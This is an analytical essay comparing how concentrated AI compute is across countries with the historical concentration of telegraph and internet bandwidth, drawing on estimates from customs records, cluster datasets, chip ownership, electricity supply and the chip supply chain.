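The NSA programs that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 were operating after the American share of traffic had, by Odlyzko's estimate, fallen to about 25%. The United States could still collect a great deal because PRISM relied on authority over companies. If two people in Brazil used an American email service, the US government could demand their messages from the company even if the nearest American cable was thousands of miles away. Tapping cables depends more on geography, and each direct link between other countries puts some traffic beyond the reach of taps at American landing stations.

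American companies have meanwhile become more important to the network. In 2016, most demand for international bandwidth came from companies that carry internet traffic for others. By 2024, almost three quarters came from content and cloud networks, with Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the main users, according to TeleGeography's *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (2025). Many of these companies run private networks, and TeleGeography's *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* reports that such networks carry a rising share of international traffic. Although the share of capacity that reaches the United States has fallen since 2003, companies subject to American law have taken over much of the capacity elsewhere.

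The same could happen with AI compute if American hyperscalers built most of their new data centers abroad. The US government would keep legal authority over the owners, but the host countries would also have authority over the sites.

### Cable sales after the telecom crash

Ownership is not a permanent source of power either. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cables and built far more capacity than customers wanted. Prices collapsed, and several owners went bankrupt between 2000 and 2002. Global Crossing, which was registered in Bermuda and run largely from the United States, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of it the following year for $250 million.

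Indian companies bought two other large networks. Reliance completed its $207 million purchase of FLAG Telecom, whose main cable ran from Britain to Japan, in 2004. VSNL paid $130 million for the worldwide cable network of Tyco, an American-run conglomerate, in 2005. Both prices were a small fraction of what the networks had cost to build. Within about three years, owners in Singapore and India had gained control of cables on several of the world's main routes, but the cables still landed in the same places.

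The United States kept considerable authority over Global Crossing after the sale. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong company that had planned to buy it jointly with the Singaporean firm, withdrew when American officials raised security objections. As a condition of approving the sale, the US government made Global Crossing sign an agreement to run its American network from a center in the United States and have American citizens handle surveillance requests. The British government had used its power to approve a sale in the same way in 1912. Global Crossing returned to American ownership in 2011, when Level 3 bought it.

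### How fast the positions eroded

The table compares the declines by calculating how long each share would take to halve if it kept falling at the same average rate.

| Position | Start | End | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| British companies' share of telegraph cable length | 67% in 1892 | 43% in 1923 | about 48 |
| US-connected share of interregional internet capacity | 98% in 2003 | 82% in 2022 | about 74 |
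| US-connected share of all international internet capacity | 42% in 2003 | 27% in 2022 | about 30 |
| US share of internet traffic | 70% around 1998 | 25% in 2008 | about 7 |

By the same calculation, the American share of installed bandwidth halved about every 25 years between 1987 and 2017. The halving times for the three internet measures range from 7 to 74 years, so the choice of measure affects the result more than the choice between the telegraph and the internet. The results also depend on the dates. Using Stronge's 23% for 2019 instead of Mauldin's 27% for 2022 would cut the halving time for the third internet measure from 30 years to about 18.

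These cases are a poor sample for estimating how long dominance usually lasts. The British telegraph and the early American internet are well known partly because their central positions weakened, so a list of such cases will make decline look inevitable. SWIFT is a counterexample, having grown from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. No rival had replaced it, even after governments had used it for surveillance and sanctions.

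The comparison with AI compute is also imperfect because a data center can be useful without being a hub. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a developer can train a model on a cluster that nobody else uses. Farrell and Newman say their argument may not apply to goods with many suppliers and no need for a shared network. Their theory may fit the supply of AI chips better than it fits data centers, since the chip supply has chokepoints.

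Another difference is that a country could keep a large share of the telegraph network for decades using old equipment. In 1920 the British government was negotiating to buy an Atlantic telegraph cable from 1874 for £570,000, a little over half the price of a new one. AI compute, however, has been growing so quickly that a country that stopped adding chips would have only a small share of the world total within two years.

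## Counts of AI compute by country

Hilbert could build his series because national authorities report phone and broadband subscriptions to the ITU. No agency collects comparable figures for AI chips, so researchers have to infer where the chips are. Some searched for announcements of large clusters, while others followed chips through customs records or estimated what each big buyer owns. All of these methods put the United States far ahead and China second, but estimates of China's share range from about 7 to 15%.

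### Clusters on the public record

Companies often announce their large clusters and how many chips they contain. Konstantin Pilz of Georgetown University and three colleagues collected such announcements for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025. They ran automated Google searches, went through existing lists of supercomputers, and looked up each system's chips, owner and location by hand. They found 501 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025, and added 225 older ones.

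The dataset includes a system only if it was on a single campus, used chips suited to training large AI models, and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. In March 2025, when Colossus led with 200,000 chips, a new cluster needed roughly 2,000 similar chips to qualify. A country with a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips each would not appear in the dataset, although its clusters would together have half as many chips as Colossus. The threshold therefore makes countries that build very large sites look somewhat more dominant than they are.

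By this count, the United States had about 70% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2019 and 75% in March 2025. China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% in early 2022, then fell to 15%. If the peak was real, China lost more than half its share in about three years, faster than any large holder of bandwidth did in Hilbert's data. But Pilz and colleagues suspect that the peak may be an artifact of incomplete data. The world total was so small then that a few systems could change national shares a great deal. Colossus had over 50 times the performance of the leading system of 2019.

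The kind of machine in the dataset also changed. Companies owned 40% of the recorded performance in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Many of the early systems belonged to governments and universities, which used them mainly for scientific research. Britain, Germany and Japan were important in that kind of computing but have only small shares of AI supercomputers. The United States had similar shares in 2019 and 2025, but of rather different industries.

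Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. This would not affect national shares if they had found the same fraction everywhere, but some owners are more secretive than others. Google, for example, publishes very little about where it uses its own chips. If the researchers found 15% of the capacity in every country except China, where they found 5%, the recorded shares of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else would correspond to true shares of about 58%, 35% and 8%. China would have had as much capacity as the United States if the fraction found had been five times as high for American capacity as for Chinese capacity.

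Researchers disagree about how much Chinese secrecy affects the data. Pilz and colleagues think that Chinese owners may have become more secretive but that this did not reduce the dataset's coverage. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound and left China out of its chart of planned clusters because so little is known about China's plans.

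China's share also depends on the version of the dataset. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an undated third-party chart, includes 482 clusters and gives the United States 77.6% and China 10.8%. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) covers only the very largest sites. It reports that Epoch AI was tracking just over 60 of them in July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, and that China had three of the top 60. This total includes planned capacity, since some of the sites are still under construction.

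### Estimates from customs records

AI chips can be traced even if their buyers announce nothing. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, in which a factory connects the processor to its memory and encloses them in a finished part. Most countries therefore have to import their chips, and customs authorities record the imports. Epoch AI combined these records with data on domestic production to get its figures of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China.

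A simplified example shows how to convert trade figures into a national share of AI compute. Suppose a country imports $10 billion of AI servers, re-exports $6.5 billion of them and keeps the remaining $3.5 billion. The hardware for Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip. At that price, $3.5 billion buys 100,000 chips, or about 0.6% of the world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Trade figures exclude chips that are made and used in the same country, so an analyst has to add those separately. This matters mostly for China, where Huawei makes its Ascend chips.

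Counts of AI compute by country must subtract exports because a chip can cross several borders. A factory in one country may install it in a server and ship the server to a data center in another. If the first country does not record that export, the chip appears to have stayed there.

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $35,000 per chip, the difference is about 90,000 chips. An analyst would count these chips in Malaysia or China depending on which country's records they used. The chips are only about half a percent of the world total, so the choice hardly affects the American share, but it could change Malaysia's rank.

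Prices are another source of error. If one country's buyers paid twice as much for the same chips, perhaps because they had to buy through middlemen, an analyst who used a single world price would estimate twice as much compute as that country had. Converting each chip model separately reduces the problem, but customs forms do not always list the model.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's estimate. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, which the report attributes to weaker chip models and export controls.

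The American share has been rising. 何 reports that the United States received 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts annual growth in the world's total at 2.6 times. At that rate, about 38% of the compute in mid-2026 had been added in the previous six months. If the 72% includes those months, the United States had received about 68% of the compute added before 2026.

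The bandwidth series has a similar pattern, but only for China after 2011. The United States lost share during most of the years it led.

### Third to tenth place

All countries other than the United States and China together hold 18% of AI compute. The third-largest holder must have less than 10%, or it would be ahead of China. The tenth-largest can have at most about 2%, because the third through tenth must share the 18%. Malaysia is a strong candidate for third place because of the data centers in Johor, but the ranking below the top two is much less certain.

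Among countries with this little compute, a single project can change the ranking. Oracle and Tencent's reported deal for 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia would provide about 0.6% of the world total if each chip equaled one H100, which could move a host country up several places.

Published rankings can also be badly wrong. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, ranks the United Arab Emirates second with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, Saudi Arabia third with 7 million and South Korea fourth with 5.1 million. It gives China only 400,000. Its figure for the United States, 39.6 million, is more than twice the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world. Voronoi also credits the Emirates with about 188,000 chips, so each would have to be as fast as 120 H100s, while one of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3. The ranking probably combines the planned capacity of some very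 large projects with the chips already installed, so it is not a reliable source for filling in the missing places.

Data center counts are also a poor measure of a country's AI compute, because they give a small site the same weight as Colossus 2. Three or four huge sites can have more compute than several hundred ordinary ones. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the United States hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country. Its lead over China in compute is smaller, at about seven to one.

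The exact order of countries makes little difference to how concentrated AI compute is overall. The United States and China together have 82% of it, a larger share than the ten largest holders of bandwidth had in any year reported above.

### Counts by owner

The five American hyperscalers increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The count relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains that the count also covers other large American cloud companies, the developer xAI, and Chinese customers as a single group.

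Epoch AI infers what the Chinese group owns largely from the type of chip. Nvidia designed the H800 and H20, and AMD the MI308X, to comply with American export rules, so the vast majority went to Chinese companies. Epoch AI also assigns Huawei's Ascend chips to this group. A company belongs to the group if it is based in China, whether or not the government owns its chips.

The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, which may be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents without smuggling by the end of 2025, or 7% of the world total. Adding the median estimate for smuggling raises this to about 11%, close to the customs-based figure of 10%. Adding the top of the estimated range would raise it to about 16%. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but Epoch AI made both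 estimates, so they may share errors.

American ownership must be higher than 71%, since that figure leaves out xAI, the cloud company CoreWeave and every other American owner. If Chinese companies own 7%, the American share is between 71% and 93%, because the remaining 22% includes both smaller American companies and owners in the rest of the world.

Ownership is less concentrated among companies than among countries. If the five hyperscalers had equal shares of the 71% and every other owner were tiny, the effective number of owners would be about ten, but the actual number is lower because the five shares are unequal. Still, several large companies compete under one government, so a rule that applied to all of them would cover most of the world's AI compute.

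### Counts by user

Cloud companies rent out much of what they own. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon supplied between 2022 and 2025. It subtracts sales to China and to companies without a cloud business, which leaves about 16 million. It then subtracts compute reserved for American frontier labs, which leaves about 9 million available to rent.

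The users of up to 45% of this compute could therefore be in a different country from its owners. If Chinese developers rented a tenth of these 9 million H100-equivalents, they would have another 900,000, about half as much as China had at home at the end of 2025. China's share of compute, counted by user rather than owner, would rise by around five percentage points. This is only an illustration, since cloud companies do not publish their customers' nationalities.

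Frontier labs are easier to study than other users of AI compute, but *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) describes its estimates of the labs' compute as more tentative than Epoch AI's usual data. The rest of the compute has many other uses, including running AI features in products such as Google search.

The country "using" AI compute could mean the developer's country or the user's. When someone in India uses an AI feature in Google search, a count by developer assigns the compute to the United States. Counting by the user's location would be closer to Hilbert's measure of bandwidth, and would almost certainly make AI compute look less concentrated, because American companies have users all over the world.

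Counting by a company's home country also gives different results from counting by where it operates in the rest of the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a position in each. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection is enough to show that a government has control.

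The United States ranks first in AI compute whether one counts it by where it is hosted or by who owns it, and American developers also dominate frontier AI development. The choice of measure matters much more for countries like Malaysia, which can rank high as hosts while owning and using very little of the compute on their territory.

### Compute for frontier training

A country's total compute does not show whether enough of it is in one place to train a leading model. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Colossus 2, in the United States, has about fourteen times the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The United States as a whole has only about seven times as much compute as China.

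China could therefore be further behind in large training runs than its 10% share suggests. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence, since other Chinese companies may have larger data centers that outsiders know less about. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, which would make the size of the largest site less important. Pilz and colleagues expect this to become more common as single sites run short of power.

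Data on finished models show a similar concentration in two countries. Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, splitting a model's compute equally when it has developers in more than one country. In the data to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of this compute, although the rest of the world has 18% of the hardware.

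Poleg assigns each model to its developer's country, so a model that an American company trained in Malaysia would count as American. The figures therefore don't show that chips in other countries are unsuitable for training. The database also includes only notable models, and its training estimates leave out the compute that companies later use to serve them. Poleg's figures are best used as evidence of who develops the leading models.

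The cluster dataset contains about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025, but only 10 to 20% of all capacity, so it is more useful for finding the largest training sites than for estimating national totals. A government that wanted to regulate only the largest training runs would need to find relatively few sites, many of them already public. Finding all the chips that can run a finished model would be much harder.

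### AI compute and bandwidth on the same scale

The effective number of countries makes it possible to compare AI compute directly with bandwidth. The following is an original calculation from Hilbert's shares for 2014 and Epoch AI's customs-based shares. For bandwidth, the formula takes the shares of China, the United States and the third country, then treats the next seven as equal at about 3.6% each:

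effective number = 1 / (0.29² + 0.13² + 0.08² + 7 × 0.036²) ≈ 1 / 0.116 ≈ 8.6

The other 162 countries were so small that including them would barely change the result. For AI compute:

effective number = 1 / (0.72² + 0.10²) = 1 / 0.528 ≈ 1.9

The second calculation leaves out the 18% held by other countries. If that 18% were as concentrated as possible, with one country at almost 10% and another at just over 8%, the effective number would be about 1.8. The uncertainty about third to tenth place therefore has almost no effect on the effective number.

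| What is counted | United States | China | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded AI clusters, 2019 | 70% | 20% | about 1.9 |
| Recorded AI clusters, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | about 1.7 |
| AI compute added since 2022, by hosting | 72% | 10% | about 1.9 |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by ownership | 71 to 93% | about 7% | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Installed bandwidth, 2014 | 13% | 29% | about 8.6 |
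| Installed bandwidth, 2017 | 12% | 37% | about 6 |

Errors in the Chinese figures are unlikely to close the gap. In the earlier example, where researchers found Chinese clusters only a third as often as others, China's true share was 35%, which would raise the effective number to only about 2.2. The American share largely determines the result, because when one country has 72%, the effective number stays below 2 however the others divide the rest. For AI compute to become as spread out as bandwidth was in 2017, the leader's share would have to fall to about 40% or less.

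Each country's share could also depend on the unit used. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but a chip's memory and its connections to other chips also affect how quickly it can run a model. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for ordinary compute. Newer chips probably explain much of the difference. Since the United States has received an especially large share of these chips, it may have more than 72% of the capacity to run agents.

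A more serious problem is that the two datasets cover different stages of a technology's development. The customs-based estimate covers less than five years of a new technology, while Hilbert's series began when telephone networks were already about a century old. The early years of broadband may be a fairer match, but Japan and South Korea together reached only 28% of the world's bandwidth. No country's share exceeded China's 37% in the data to 2017, so the bandwidth record contains no example of a country starting with 72%.

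## Why bandwidth and compute settle where they do

No country dominated bandwidth as the United States dominates AI compute, probably mainly because a broadband line has to end where a subscriber lives. A country's share of installed bandwidth is therefore its share of the world's population multiplied by its bandwidth per person relative to the world average.

In 2017 China had about 18% of the world's people and 37% of its bandwidth, or about twice the world average per person. The United States had a little over 4% of the people and 12% of the bandwidth, or nearly three times the average. A country with 4% of the world's people would need about 60 times as much bandwidth per person as everyone else to hold 72% of the total. The widest gap Hilbert found between rich countries and the rest was about 22-fold. Population and income made a share like 72% practically impossible, though they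 don't set an exact ceiling.

Training an AI model has no such limit, because the chips can be far from the people who will use the model. A country with few people could host a lot of the world's training, and the leading country can have most of the compute without having most of the users.

### Delay and data-location rules

Running a finished model is different because somebody may be waiting for the answer. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a request from Singapore to Northern Virginia, some 15,500 kilometers away, needs at least 155 milliseconds for the round trip. Some tasks require several exchanges between the service handling the request and the computer running the model, and each exchange adds another round trip.

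*AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (Luo and Yang, 2026) sets a time limit for each of four kinds of task. The table compares these limits with the minimum time data takes to travel between Singapore and Virginia.

| Task | Time limit | Exchanges | Minimum travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat or coding assistant | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds | 1 to 2 | 0.16 to 0.31 seconds |
| Ordinary question | 0.5 to 1.5 seconds | 1 to 3 | 0.16 to 0.47 seconds |
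| Agent working in the background | 5 to 60 seconds | 3 to 10 | 0.47 to 1.6 seconds |
| Batch of documents | minutes to hours | varies | negligible |

Distance rules out only some of the live tasks. The limits must also cover queueing and computing time, and real cables do not follow the shortest route, so ordinary questions have less margin than they appear to. But the strictest limits may be stricter than most users need. *Edge-First Language Model Inference* (2025) reports that popular services run from central sites such as the United States already have network delays from about 48 milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, depending on the provider and the user's location.

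A nearby data center isn't always faster, either. For *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) sent over 900,000 short requests to a small Claude model in six regions of Amazon's cloud and measured how long the first word took to arrive. The typical request was fastest when it stayed in its own region. But in London, Virginia and Oregon, sending the slowest requests to another continent would have reduced the worst waits. Martin and Dogar think the cause is queues for busy chips, although they could only observe Amazon's system from outside. They also found that Claude Opus 4.1, a much more capable model, was available in only three of the cloud's regions, so many of its users must already have been far from the chips.

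The law can tie computing to a place even when delay does not. A hospital or bank may have to keep its customers' data in a particular country or region, and Luo and Yang exclude any location the law forbids before they compare costs. Cloud companies sell services built around such rules. *HACO* (2026) describes two options on Amazon's Bedrock service, one that can send a request to data centers around the world and one that keeps it within a chosen geographic area.

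Data-location rules affect where chips are located more than who owns them. If a European rule required a bank's AI requests to stay in Europe, Amazon could comply by running the model in Frankfurt, and the chips would still belong to an American company. The rules could spread some inference over more countries, but it is hard to estimate how much. Luo and Yang had to assume how common each kind of task is, so their simulation cannot show what share of all AI compute must stay near its users.

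### Cheap electricity and fast connections

Data centers that do not need to be near their users can go wherever they are cheapest to run. Rice Business' *What Really Drives Data Center Location Decisions in the U.S.?* summarizes a study by Tommy Pan Fang and Shane Greenstein, who used American data from 2018 and 2019 to compare where two kinds of data center were located. Centers that rent space to many companies were clustered in cities, and every metropolitan area with more than 700,000 residents had at least one. Cloud companies built a few enormous sites in less populated places, where electricity, land and construction cost less. Tax breaks mattered less to them than reliable power and good network connections.

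The rented centers tend to be near their users, much as bandwidth is, while the locations of the cloud sites depend much less on where users are. Most AI compute is probably located more like the cloud sites, although the data predate the AI boom.

Older telecommunication networks still influenced where the cloud companies went, and therefore where compute is today. Ashburn in Northern Virginia became a data center hub partly because many networks already met there, and the region now has roughly 13% of the world's operating data center capacity. However, the links that attracted data centers to Ashburn were long-distance links, which Hilbert's totals do not include.

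Studies of other places give similar lists of causes. *Optimal County-Level Siting of Data Centers* (2026) reports that earlier research pointed to utility prices, networks and closeness to population centers. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026), a global study, adds the quality of national institutions.

The main reason for China's small share of AI compute is more likely to be difficulty getting good chips than a shortage of electricity. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the United States uses about 45% of the world's data center electricity, China 25% and Europe 15%. China has only a tenth of the world's AI compute. The electricity shares imply an effective number of countries between 3.2 and 3.8, compared with 1.9 for AI compute.

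In the United States and Europe, the wait for electricity has become a bigger problem than the price. Companies can build a large data center in one to two years, but Qu and colleagues report that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build. The wait for a grid connection is five to seven years in Northern Virginia and over a decade in parts of the United Kingdom's queue. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies that want to generate their own electricity from gas may wait four to seven years for a new turbine.

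Newkirk and colleagues calculate how much a company should be willing to pay to avoid the wait. They take the usual lifetime cost of electricity from each source and add the value of the computing the company loses while waiting for power. Solar panels and batteries with no grid connection are rarely the cheapest source by the usual measure. Counting the lost computing makes a version that runs entirely on direct current the cheapest option in 85% of locations in the continental United States, or 55% if gas turbines arrive sooner.

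Direct current saves 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in their model, or 18%, which implies that the electricity still costs about 40 cents. This is several times what American factories usually pay. By a rough calculation, it could still make sense if it lets the chips start running sooner. One H100, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses about one kilowatt, so if off-grid electricity costs 30 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the chip costs 30 cents more per hour to run. In September 2026 an H100 rented for about $2.75 an hour, or $2.35 after basic running costs (Zeoli, 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). The income from starting one year earlier would therefore cover the extra cost of electricity for almost eight years.

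The calculation overstates the loss for a company that can delay buying chips until power is available. But the basic point holds because chips account for most of the investment and earn money quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that, at the cloud prices quoted in October 2025, a new AI data center would pay for itself in about a year, with a considerable margin for error.

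Long waits at home could push AI compute abroad. Qu and colleagues modeled placing new data centers wherever energy, water, fiber, land and financing are most favorable and sending computing work there over fiber. In their model, the favored locations are Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula, and construction costs fall by 44 to 47%. Network delay would not be a serious obstacle for the Gulf. Dubai is about 4,900 kilometers from Frankfurt and 1,900 from Mumbai, so the minimum round trips are roughly 49 and 19 milliseconds.

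The two studies have different implications for the American share. If Newkirk and colleagues are right, companies can stay in the United States and avoid most grid queues by building their own power supply. Qu and colleagues show that going abroad could be cheaper, but they leave permission to buy advanced chips out of their list of constraints. For the Gulf states, that permission is at least as important as electricity. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are investing in AI data centers, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that the United States could block their supply of chips if it saw the projects as a threat to its lead.

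None of this has a close equivalent in Hilbert's data. A home broadband connection uses very little electricity, and no operator has to wait five years for a power line before connecting a village. A country's electricity supply could therefore change its share of AI compute in a way the bandwidth record gives no reason to expect.

### Capital and cloud companies

Bandwidth and compute both need a lot of capital, but different people pay for it. Subscribers ultimately pay for access networks, which helps explain why bandwidth roughly followed national income. A data center's customers and investors can be anywhere. In Qu and colleagues' model, a project can raise money locally at the country's own cost of capital, or a multinational company can finance it at a global rate plus an allowance for the country's risk. With multinational financing, a fairly small economy can host far more compute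 than it could afford to buy.

Few companies can invest on the scale of Amazon, which reported in its annual filing that the original cost of its servers and networking equipment rose from $113 billion to $172 billion during 2025 (Amazon, 2026). Countries that want AI compute therefore compete partly for the business of a few companies, most of them American.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the American lead to the country's cloud companies. As AI clusters changed from scientific instruments into commercial equipment, the countries that gained were those whose companies could sell computing to customers. In 2019 Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 68% of the world cloud market. American organizations were involved in 338 of the 476 notable AI models in Epoch AI's database in early 2025, and trained 18 of the 25 largest. Better models then attracted users and investors, whose money bought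 more chips for building still better models.

The explanation accounts convincingly for who owns the chips but less well for where they are, since an American company could have put most of its chips in Canada or Norway. It also doesn't explain how the United States got such a large share to begin with. In Pilz and colleagues' own data, the country had about 70% of AI cluster performance in 2019, when the largest machine was a government supercomputer. The cloud companies can explain how the United States kept its share as ownership moved from laboratories to businesses.

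Bandwidth had no equally powerful group of international buyers. Large telecommunications companies invested abroad, but the subscribers to each new network still had to come from the country where it was built. Amazon, by contrast, can fill a data center in Oregon with work from customers in fifty countries.

### The chip supply chain

Telecom operators have long been able to buy equipment from several suppliers, including Ericsson in Sweden, Nokia in Finland, Samsung in South Korea, and Huawei and ZTE in China. If one government blocks a sale, an operator can often buy elsewhere. But a government can also block the sale of parts that the suppliers need. In 2018 ZTE had to halt its main operations after the United States barred American companies from supplying it.

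Buyers of advanced AI chips have much less choice. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of these chips, and Stanford HAI attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia alone. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, prints the designs onto silicon wafers and, according to Stanford HAI, makes almost every leading AI chip. To print the smallest features, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

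The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American company Micron. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

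| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| Processor manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea for the first two companies, United States for all three |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
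| Running the data center | Cloud companies and other owners | Host country, owner's home country |

The United States appears at every manufacturing step in the table because its export law can cover foreign products made with American technology, and all the foreign companies listed depend on some American technology. It has used this power to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. According to Epoch AI, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American restrictions effectively closed that market.

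The other governments have power over fewer steps, but each could do great damage. If Taiwan stopped TSMC's exports, American designers would have nowhere else to send most of their work. TSMC's American expansion began operating in 2025 and puts some manufacturing directly under American law, but the chips still need memory, which comes mostly from South Korean companies. Taiwan and South Korea both rely on the United States for their defense, so they are unlikely to use their power against it.

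China is trying to build its own version of the chain, with Huawei as a designer. A country that cannot complete one step gains little from being good at the others. Pilz and colleagues identify lithography as China's most serious difficulty, because the country cannot import the most advanced machines and has struggled to make its own.

Shortages also limit which countries can add compute. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers took 80 to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity by late 2025 and nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. They used only about 11% of the most advanced processor wafers, because phones and other products need those too. Memory replaced packaging as the main bottleneck in early 2025, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Until it ends, a government with plenty of land and electricity may be unable to get the chips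 it wants because other buyers ordered them earlier.

A country that helps make AI chips does not necessarily get the data centers that use them. Taiwan and the Netherlands are indispensable to the chip supply, yet they and all other countries outside the United States and China together hold only 18% of AI compute. Without government restrictions, the suppliers would sell to anyone who could pay, so these chokepoints keep compute concentrated only when a government uses them to refuse some buyers.

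The telegraph also had a chokepoint, because one British firm made most of the cables, but foreign rivals still built competing routes within a few decades. The chip supply chain looks harder to copy because a rival has to master several difficult steps at once, but the telegraph's history is a reason not to assume the barrier is permanent.

### How long the equipment lasts

A network built long ago can keep a country near the top of a ranking if the equipment still works and newer equipment is not much better. Engineers generally design submarine fiber cables to last about 25 years, and some telegraph cables lasted longer. Operators can also make an old fiber line much faster by replacing the electronics at each end, so the cable in the ground, which is the most expensive part of the network, doesn't go out of date when the electronics do.

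The buildings and electrical equipment of a data center last about as long as a cable. Amazon spreads the cost of its buildings over up to 40 years. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a study of a French public supercomputer, assumes 25 years for the power equipment and 20 for the cooling. The chips last a much shorter time. Amazon allows five to six years for servers, and Fortune (2026) contrasts similar periods with the 40 to 45 years over which companies wrote off steel mills and railroad tracks.

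How long AI chips last is disputed, partly because people define lifespan differently. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years and cites an unnamed Google architect who thinks heavily used chips wear out in that time. Zeoli collects evidence against this. Cloud companies kept several older Nvidia models in service for seven to nine years. At an American research computing center, technicians replaced only six of 1,056 chips, an annual rate of 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for its successor, the H100. These records are better evidence about physical wear than an anonymous estimate.

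Chips stop being useful for the most demanding work sooner. Epoch AI measured how long after each chip design's release developers kept using it to train models that were among the ten largest of their time. For five recent designs, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The French supercomputer follows a similar pattern, with five or six years of intensive use and then several years of lighter work.

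*DumpsterCluster* (2026) found from eBay listings that by March 2026 the A100 GPU had lost 84% of its original price after about six years, and the older V100 had lost over 99% after about eight. Rents have fallen more slowly. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and Zeoli gives a current price of $1.02 to $1.58. Running an A100 costs only about 40 cents an hour, so its owner still has a reason to keep it on.

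A shortage can extend a chip's working life. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026 as cloud capacity sold out. Forecasting when chips will be retired therefore also requires predicting how many new chips will be available.

Much of the public argument is about accounting. Hyperscalers used to spread the cost of servers over three or four years and now spread it over five or six, which lowers their reported annual expenses. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest companies will understate these expenses by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its period to five and a half. Cooper (2026) replies in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that companies can reasonably choose different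 periods because they plan to replace similar equipment at different times.

Neither side shows how long a chip contributes to a country's share of AI compute. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes between a chip's value in the accounts, its resale price, and its replacement value, which is what the same amount of computing would cost today. Replacement value is the most relevant of the three to national shares. A working A100 can do only about a third as many operations per second as an H100, and newer chips are faster still, so old chips that still work do little to protect a country's share.

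Chips are replaced often, which makes national shares of compute easier to change, but the longer life of data center sites slows that change. A building with a 25-year power system can hold four or more generations of chips, and its owner is unlikely to abandon a grid connection that would take five years to get elsewhere. After the telecom crash, cables changed owners but stayed where they were, and the same would probably happen to data centers if their owners failed, although a new owner could ship the chips abroad.

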